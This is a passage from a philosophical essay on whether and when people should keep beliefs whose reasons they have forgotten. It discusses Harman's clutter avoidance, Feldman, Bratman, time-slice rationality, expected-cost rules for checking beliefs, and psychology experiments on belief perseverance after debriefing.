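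Peirce objects to tenacity because it fails to make beliefs last, so his objection doesn't apply to a hermit whose beliefs do last. The hermit's beliefs are stable, like those of a finite reasoner whose update rule never changes its beliefs, but that doesn't make them rational.

Sensible people also leave most of their beliefs alone, because they don't have time to go back over the evidence. Peirce saw saving time as an advantage of tenacity. Indiana University's *Knowledge of Education* quotes him describing people who seize on the first alternative and hold to it, and so waste no time making up their minds. But unlike the hermit, a sensible person doesn't hide from contrary evidence, and she will look again if she gets a reason to. It is hard to say what counts as such a reason.

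### Keeping the conclusion and losing the reasons

Gilbert Harman gave an influential answer in his 1986 book *Change in View*, which contrasts two theories (see Feldman's 1989 review). On what he calls the foundations theory, people must keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief that lacks an adequate one. On his own coherence theory, a person should give up a belief only if she comes to think her reasons for it are no good.

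Suppose the traveller believes that her cousin lives in Leeds but can't remember how she knows. On the foundations theory, she should stop believing it. On Harman's theory, she can keep the belief until she learns, say, that she got it from an address book ten years out of date.

Harman argues that the foundations theory would require people to give up most of their beliefs, since they generally can't remember their justifications. He adds that they shouldn't try to remember them, because this would fill their minds with information they don't need. He relies on a principle he calls clutter avoidance, which Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota quote in *In Defense of Clutter* as "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Harman thinks people have limited cognitive resources and shouldn't waste them on trivial beliefs. He uses the same principle to argue that nobody ought to believe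 all the consequences of their beliefs.

Storing reasons can take a lot of memory. Suppose a reasoner can store 100 sentences, and each of its conclusions is the last line of a different ten-line proof. It can keep ten conclusions with their proofs, or 100 without them.

Some of Harman's other principles also favour keeping beliefs. A person who has to revise her beliefs should add and drop as few explicit beliefs as she can. She should not give up a belief she could immediately and rationally reinstate. She may even keep beliefs she knows are inconsistent, if she has no time to find the source of the problem and is careful not to draw conclusions from the inconsistency.

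But discarding reasons has drawbacks too. Suppose that, before realising it was a holiday, the traveller inferred from "the 9:15 will run" that she would reach her sister's house by noon. If she kept no record of that inference, she may stop believing that the train will run but still believe that she will arrive by noon. Unless a later thought makes her question this, she has a stable belief with nothing to support it. When Dantas's nonmonotonic reasoner withdraws a conclusion, it also deletes everything it derived from that conclusion, which requires a record of what was derived from what. Jon Doyle's "truth maintenance system", a computer program from 1979, keeps records of this kind.

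Feldman thinks Harman overlooks a third possibility, that people often acquire new justifications for old beliefs. When he wrote the review, Feldman no longer knew how he had first learned that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him about the governor, and those facts could justify the belief. He contrasts this with a belief that next Sunday, the day of a family picnic, will be sunny, held without a forecast or any reason to trust his memory on the matter. Harman's rule allows him to keep this belief as long as he doesn't think his reasons were bad. Feldman thinks the belief is unjustified, which seems right.

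His proposal also uses much less memory than the foundations theory, because a single belief about how reliable one is on a topic can support thousands of particular beliefs about that topic.

In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) criticises Harman for arguing that one of two methods is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. Millgram regards these arguments as a lesson in the pitfalls of such reasoning. Two are easy to see. First, a method that is too hard to use for every belief may still be right for some, just as a shopkeeper who can't file every receipt can file the large ones. Second, an easy method isn't rational merely because its rival is hard, since tenacity is easier than either method and its ease doesn't make it rational.

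Clutter avoidance also implies that evidence alone doesn't determine what a person should believe, because a belief's triviality counts against forming it. Some philosophers find this hard to accept. Jane Friedman argued in 2018 that, as a result, there may be no rules of belief revision that concern only evidence. One way to resist this conclusion is to separate the question of whether the evidence supports a belief from the question of whether examining that evidence is worth the effort.

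### When is a check worth making?

Effort clearly matters to the second question. A simple rule, which is not Harman's, shows how. Suppose that checking a belief costs 1, that acting on the belief would cost 50 if it were false, and that it has a 1% probability of being false. If the reasoner doesn't check, her expected loss is

0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

This is less than the cost of the check, so the check is not worth making, even if it would reveal any error.

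With these values, a perfect check is worth making only when the probability of error is above 2%. So the traveller can usually keep her belief about a train without checking it again. She should check again if a rumour of a strike raises the probability of error to 5%, because her expected loss is then 2.5. She should also check again if she is on her way to a job interview and missing the train would mean a loss of 500 instead of 50.

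Real checks can also give the wrong answer. If a check does so 2% of the time and the traveller always goes by it, her chance of error rises from 1% to 2%, so the check would do harm even if it took no time or effort.

The rule of checking a belief only when the expected benefit exceeds the effort can mislead someone who will rely on the belief many times but applies the rule to one occasion at a time. Suppose a man takes a pill every morning and has a 1% chance of being wrong about the dose. A wrong dose would do him 50 units of harm each day without his noticing, and a check takes effort equal to 1 unit. Each morning he reasons that a check would save him only 0.5 units on average that day, so he never checks. Over 1,000 days his expected loss is 500 units, which a single check at the start could have prevented. He should have counted every day on which he would rely on the belief.

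This mistake matters less when people soon discover their errors. If the traveller is wrong about the train, she will find out on the platform. Peirce similarly thinks that people who do routine work have little need to study the principles of reasoning, but that even the best thinkers often go wrong where their results aren't continually checked against experience.

Deciding whether to check also takes effort. If a person always had to calculate the value of a check first, she would also have to calculate whether that calculation was worth making, and so on. Cherniak raises the same problem about choosing which inferences to draw, and concludes that people must often make these choices through non-conscious mechanisms, which may be learned or inherited. He adds that at some point a person has better things to do than improve her choice of questions.

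Habits of not reconsidering are central to Michael Bratman's 1987 account of intentions. Someone who has decided to take the train tomorrow doesn't compare it with the bus again every hour. If she did, she would get little else done, and nobody could rely on her plans. Bratman holds that not reconsidering is reasonable if it comes from a habit that generally serves her well, even if reconsidering would have turned out better this time.

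Richard Holton applied this model to belief in 2014. On his account, forming a belief lets people with limited powers settle a question and rely on the answer, which works only if they resist reopening the question. Justin Dallmann argued in 2017 that obstinacy can also make a person's credences more accurate overall, because updating one credence takes time and memory that could have been used to improve others. For example, suppose someone has time to think about only one of two questions. Thinking about the first would raise her chance of being right about it from 95% to 96%, while thinking about the second would raise it from 60% to 80%. She does better to think about the second and ignore news about the first, even though that news is relevant.

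The comparison with intentions has a limit. Keeping an intention can make it a better one. For example, once the traveller has bought a train ticket, taking the train becomes a better choice. But believing that the train will run doesn't make it more likely to run. Bratman's argument gives a reason to leave a question closed, but no evidence that the answer is right.

The philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder (2014) think resistance to change is part of what belief is. They say believing something involves a disposition to treat it as true in one's reasoning. People need such dispositions because they can't keep every uncertainty in mind, and the dispositions would be of little use if they came and went for no good reason. Ross and Schroeder hold that a fully rational person doesn't change her beliefs merely because her credences or preferences have changed in ways irrelevant to the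 evidence. Suppose someone offers the traveller a bet that wins her one euro if her train runs and loses her 100,000 if it doesn't. She should refuse, so while she considers the bet she should stop treating it as true that the train will run. But she has no new evidence about the train, so she shouldn't lose the belief. Leitgeb's theory of stably high credence fits badly with this idea, because on his theory merely considering an irrelevant coin can make a belief impermissible.

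On Louis Loeb's reading, David Hume went further and explained justification itself in terms of stability. Roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a mental mechanism that tends to produce lasting beliefs. This account handles the hermit's case only if it also requires beliefs to survive reflection. His beliefs may then be unjustified because reflection would unsettle them, though he never reflects. But enough reflection also unsettles good beliefs, as Hume found in his own sceptical moods. So a defender of this view has to say how much reflection a justified belief must survive, and a finite reasoner can't do an unlimited amount.

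### Should a person's past beliefs count at all?

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, in separate works from 2015, defend time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for a person to believe at a given time depends only on her mental state at that time. Her past beliefs matter only through her present mental state, for example if she remembers having held them. No basic rule requires her to keep her beliefs, or even to update them by conditionalization. Hedden instead requires her credences to be those her present evidence supports.

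He defends the view partly with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller and builds two exact copies of her. If rationality required her to keep her earlier beliefs, we would have to settle which copy, if either, was the traveller before we could say what the copies should believe. But the copies have the same memories and evidence, and that seems to be all we need to know.

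David Christensen's criticism of epistemic conservatism, in papers of 1994 and 2000, supports the same conclusion. Epistemic conservatism is the view that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same evidence about an election, and it favours neither candidate. Ann believes that the first candidate will win, and Ben believes that the second will. If conservatism were right, each would have a justification that the other lacked, although both know the same relevant facts. Christensen thinks that when it seems reasonable to keep a belief, background knowledge explains why. For instance, the person may know that her beliefs on such matters are usually right, as Feldman did about the governor.

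This criticism doesn't affect the cost rule, which never treats a belief as evidence for itself. If Ann realises that nothing supports her belief about the election, she should put the probability that it's wrong at about 50%, and she can tell without checking that she should give it up.

Critics of time-slice rationality object that a person goes wrong if she keeps changing her mind on the same evidence, as the traveller did when she switched back and forth between Jones's report of rain and Smith's denial. If her evidence permits either belief, a time-slice theorist can't fault her at any moment, and so can't fault her at all. Hedden can reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one opinion. In this case she should have no belief about the rain, as Pollock's principle of collective defeat also implies, so she goes wrong every time she believes one of the reports. But many philosophers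 doubt that evidence always supports exactly one opinion.

Abelard Podgorski replied in 2016 that people also criticise one another for how they form and reconsider their beliefs over time. This reply is especially strong for a finite reasoner, because she takes time to reason from evidence to conclusions. By the last line of a long proof, she no longer has the first line in mind. A time-slice theorist can count her memory of having proved the earlier lines as part of her present evidence, but this evidence may be weak. If she relies on 1,000 remembered steps, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37%. Going through the proof again in her head doesn't remove the problem, because she would again rely on memory. If 37% seems too low for a careful mathematician, her steps must be more than 99.9% reliable, or she must have ways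 of catching her errors.

### Good reasons forgotten, and bad ones

These theories differ more sharply on forgotten evidence. Suppose Ann read in a good medical guide that a certain herb helps with coughs, and Ben read the same thing in an advertisement he should not have trusted. Years later, both still believe it but have forgotten where they read it, and they have equally good reasons to trust their memories. In 1999, Alvin Goldman made a similar pair of cases, about broccoli, central to the debate. The table shows what each theory implies.

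| View | Ann, who has forgotten good grounds | Ben, who has forgotten bad grounds |
|---|---|---|
| foundations theory, as Harman defines it | should give up the belief | should give up the belief |
| Harman's coherence theory | may keep it | may keep it |
| Feldman's view, or time-slice rationality | may keep it if her present evidence supports trusting her memory | may keep it on the same condition |
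| Goldman's view, on which a belief's history counts | is justified | is not justified |

Only Goldman's view distinguishes Ann's belief from Ben's, and many people share his sense that something is wrong with Ben's. Ben was wrong to form his belief, and forgetting the advertisement doesn't seem enough to correct that. But he can't use the distinction to decide what to do now, because his situation seems the same to him as Ann's does to her. So we can accept Goldman's assessment of the two beliefs and still think Ann and Ben should follow the same policy.

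Whether a reasoner should keep beliefs whose sources she has forgotten depends on how reliable her memory is. Suppose she has 1,000 such beliefs, and 950 of them are true. If she followed the foundations theory, she would lose 950 true beliefs to get rid of 50 false ones. Her score on Dantas's measure of accuracy, g, again with c equal to 1, would drop from about 0.90 to 0. If only 400 of the beliefs were true, keeping them all would give her a score of about −0.20, so she would do better to give them up. She should therefore estimate her reliability topic by topic, and she may have good reason to trust her memory about politicians but not about herbs.

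A reasoner's confidence in a belief may be a poor guide to whether she can keep it without checking her reasons again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people typically have trouble remembering where they got their information, and that a police officer's thanks for identifying a culprit can make a witness more confident without making her more reliable. A belief may therefore become firmer while its support stays the same or disappears.

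Even a reasoner that uses its memory as well as possible must forget some of its reasons. The agent in Wilson's model can't recover individual signals from its memory state, so if it later learned that its third signal was fake, it would not know how much to revise its belief.

### What happens when people learn that their evidence was false

Psychologists have tested this situation by giving people false evidence and then telling them it was false, a procedure called debriefing. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two such experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters gave them results chosen at random, and later admitted this. Participants who had received good results still rated their ability more highly than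 those who had received bad ones.

In the second experiment, observers watched the task and overheard the debriefing, and they too kept their first impressions of the participants' ability. Ross and his colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, in which they explained how impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited. This generally corrected the participants' beliefs about themselves.

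Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied beliefs unrelated to the participants' own abilities. In their first experiment, most of the 70 Stanford undergraduates read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. For half of these students, the successful firefighter took more risks, and for the other half he took fewer. They all wrote an explanation of the pattern. Two-thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the pattern and didn't know the true relationship.

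The students then estimated what percentage of good and bad firefighters' answers would be risky. Among students who had not been told that the cases were invented, those who had seen the risk-taker succeed gave good firefighters a figure 52 points higher than bad ones on average, while those who had seen the cautious man succeed gave them one 14 points lower. Among debriefed students, the first group's figure was 36 points higher and the second group's was 1 point lower. A control group that saw neither pattern put good firefighters about 26 points higher, so each debriefed group still leaned towards the pattern it had seen.

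With debriefing, the gap between the two groups fell from 66 points to 37 on this measure, and by almost 30% on the two other measures. Because this effect was not statistically significant, Anderson and colleagues conclude that the students' theories survived "virtually intact". That conclusion is too strong, since with so few students a real drop of this size could easily fail to reach significance.

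The second experiment, with 60 students in the analysis, tested whether explaining a pattern makes people hold on to it. Only some of the debriefed students had written an explanation beforehand. The table gives the difference between the average answers of students who had seen opposite patterns. A difference of zero would mean the invented cases no longer had any effect.

| Measure | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing after an explanation | Debriefing, no explanation |
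|---|---|---|---|
| estimated test answers of good and bad firefighters | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| the same for five new test questions | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| predictions about four new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Explaining the pattern helped students' belief in it survive the debriefing. Among debriefed students who had explained it, the difference in beliefs was 67% to 84% as large as among students who never learned that the cases were invented. Among the other debriefed students, it was 15% to 48% as large, and the smallest difference, in predictions about new trainees, was not statistically significant. These figures may understate the debriefing's effect, because the students who weren't debriefed wrote no explanations, and explaining may have made beliefs more extreme to begin with.

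Harman thinks people in such experiments keep their beliefs because they don't track what those beliefs depend on. He gives the example of Karen, a student who changes several opinions about her talents and her past courses because of an aptitude test, then learns days later that the results were someone else's. By then she might not know which opinions came from the test. On his theory, she may keep the new opinions unless she comes to believe they rest entirely on the test.

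This explanation fits Karen better than the Stanford students. The students were debriefed in the same session, could describe the debriefing accurately afterwards and did not doubt it. They thought it had little bearing on their own opinions, because the pattern they had seen still seemed right to them. One student who had seen the risk-taker succeed even warned that the experiment would fail, since nobody could be persuaded of the opposite. The students had not forgotten the evidence, but they seem not to have realised how much it had influenced them. The success of process debriefing supports this version of Harman's explanation, because it gave people a reason to think their grounds were bad.

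Anderson and colleagues put more weight on people's explanations. If someone explains the pattern by imagining a firefighter who braves the flames while a timid colleague stands by, the story remains plausible after the two cases turn out to be fake. They accept that keeping the belief can then be reasonable, because fake evidence may lead a person to think of a real cause or remember real examples. But students who had seen the opposite pattern thought of equally good stories, and the two groups can't both have been right. This problem is close to Christensen's objection to conservatism. A student who realised that she thought of reasons for only one side because of which booklet she happened to receive should look for reasons on the other side before she relies on her story.

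A debriefing removes evidence completely, whereas a study with contrary findings only adds to it. This makes it harder to criticise people who keep their opinions when studies conflict, as in the capital punishment experiment that Wilson discusses. In Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Conflicting Evidence*, the psychologist Stephanie Anglin says she might not change her beliefs after seeing two studies with opposite results. She has found that whether people resist scientific evidence depends on its quality.

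More recent experiments have tested how to make a correction last. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 373 students a short video of a theft, then asked some of them questions that contained false details. One question mentioned a woman's red jacket, although her jacket was grey. About a week after a standard debriefing, some students still gave the false details as answers. In a second study, with 439 people, an improved debriefing removed the effect of the false details when the researchers named them and explained what was wrong with them. A general warning that a study contained false information leaves people to work out which of their memories to distrust, which is hard when they don't know where a memory came from.

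The week's delay also allows a different failure from the one in the Stanford experiments. A person may accept a correction, then forget it and still hold the false belief. Because she no longer remembers her reason to doubt, Harman's rule permits her to go on believing something she once knew was baseless.

Corrections can also remove a belief but leave the memory. Greenspan and Loftus describe a 2013 experiment in which interviewers persuaded some people that they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. After the debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory retracted it. Another 38% no longer believed the ride had happened but still seemed to remember it, and only one person both remembered and believed it. So people can keep a vivid memory without trusting it, as long as they also remember that it is false.

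Learning about one mistake may protect people against others. *Enhancing misinformation correction*, by the Canadian anti-misinformation project ScienceUpFirst, describes a study in which convincing counterarguments combined with training about belief perseverance reduced people's attachment to discredited views. *Fool me twice* (2020) followed up 630 people six months after a study that had shown them invented political news. According to Greenspan and Loftus, people who had taken part and been debriefed were less likely to fall for other fake stories later.
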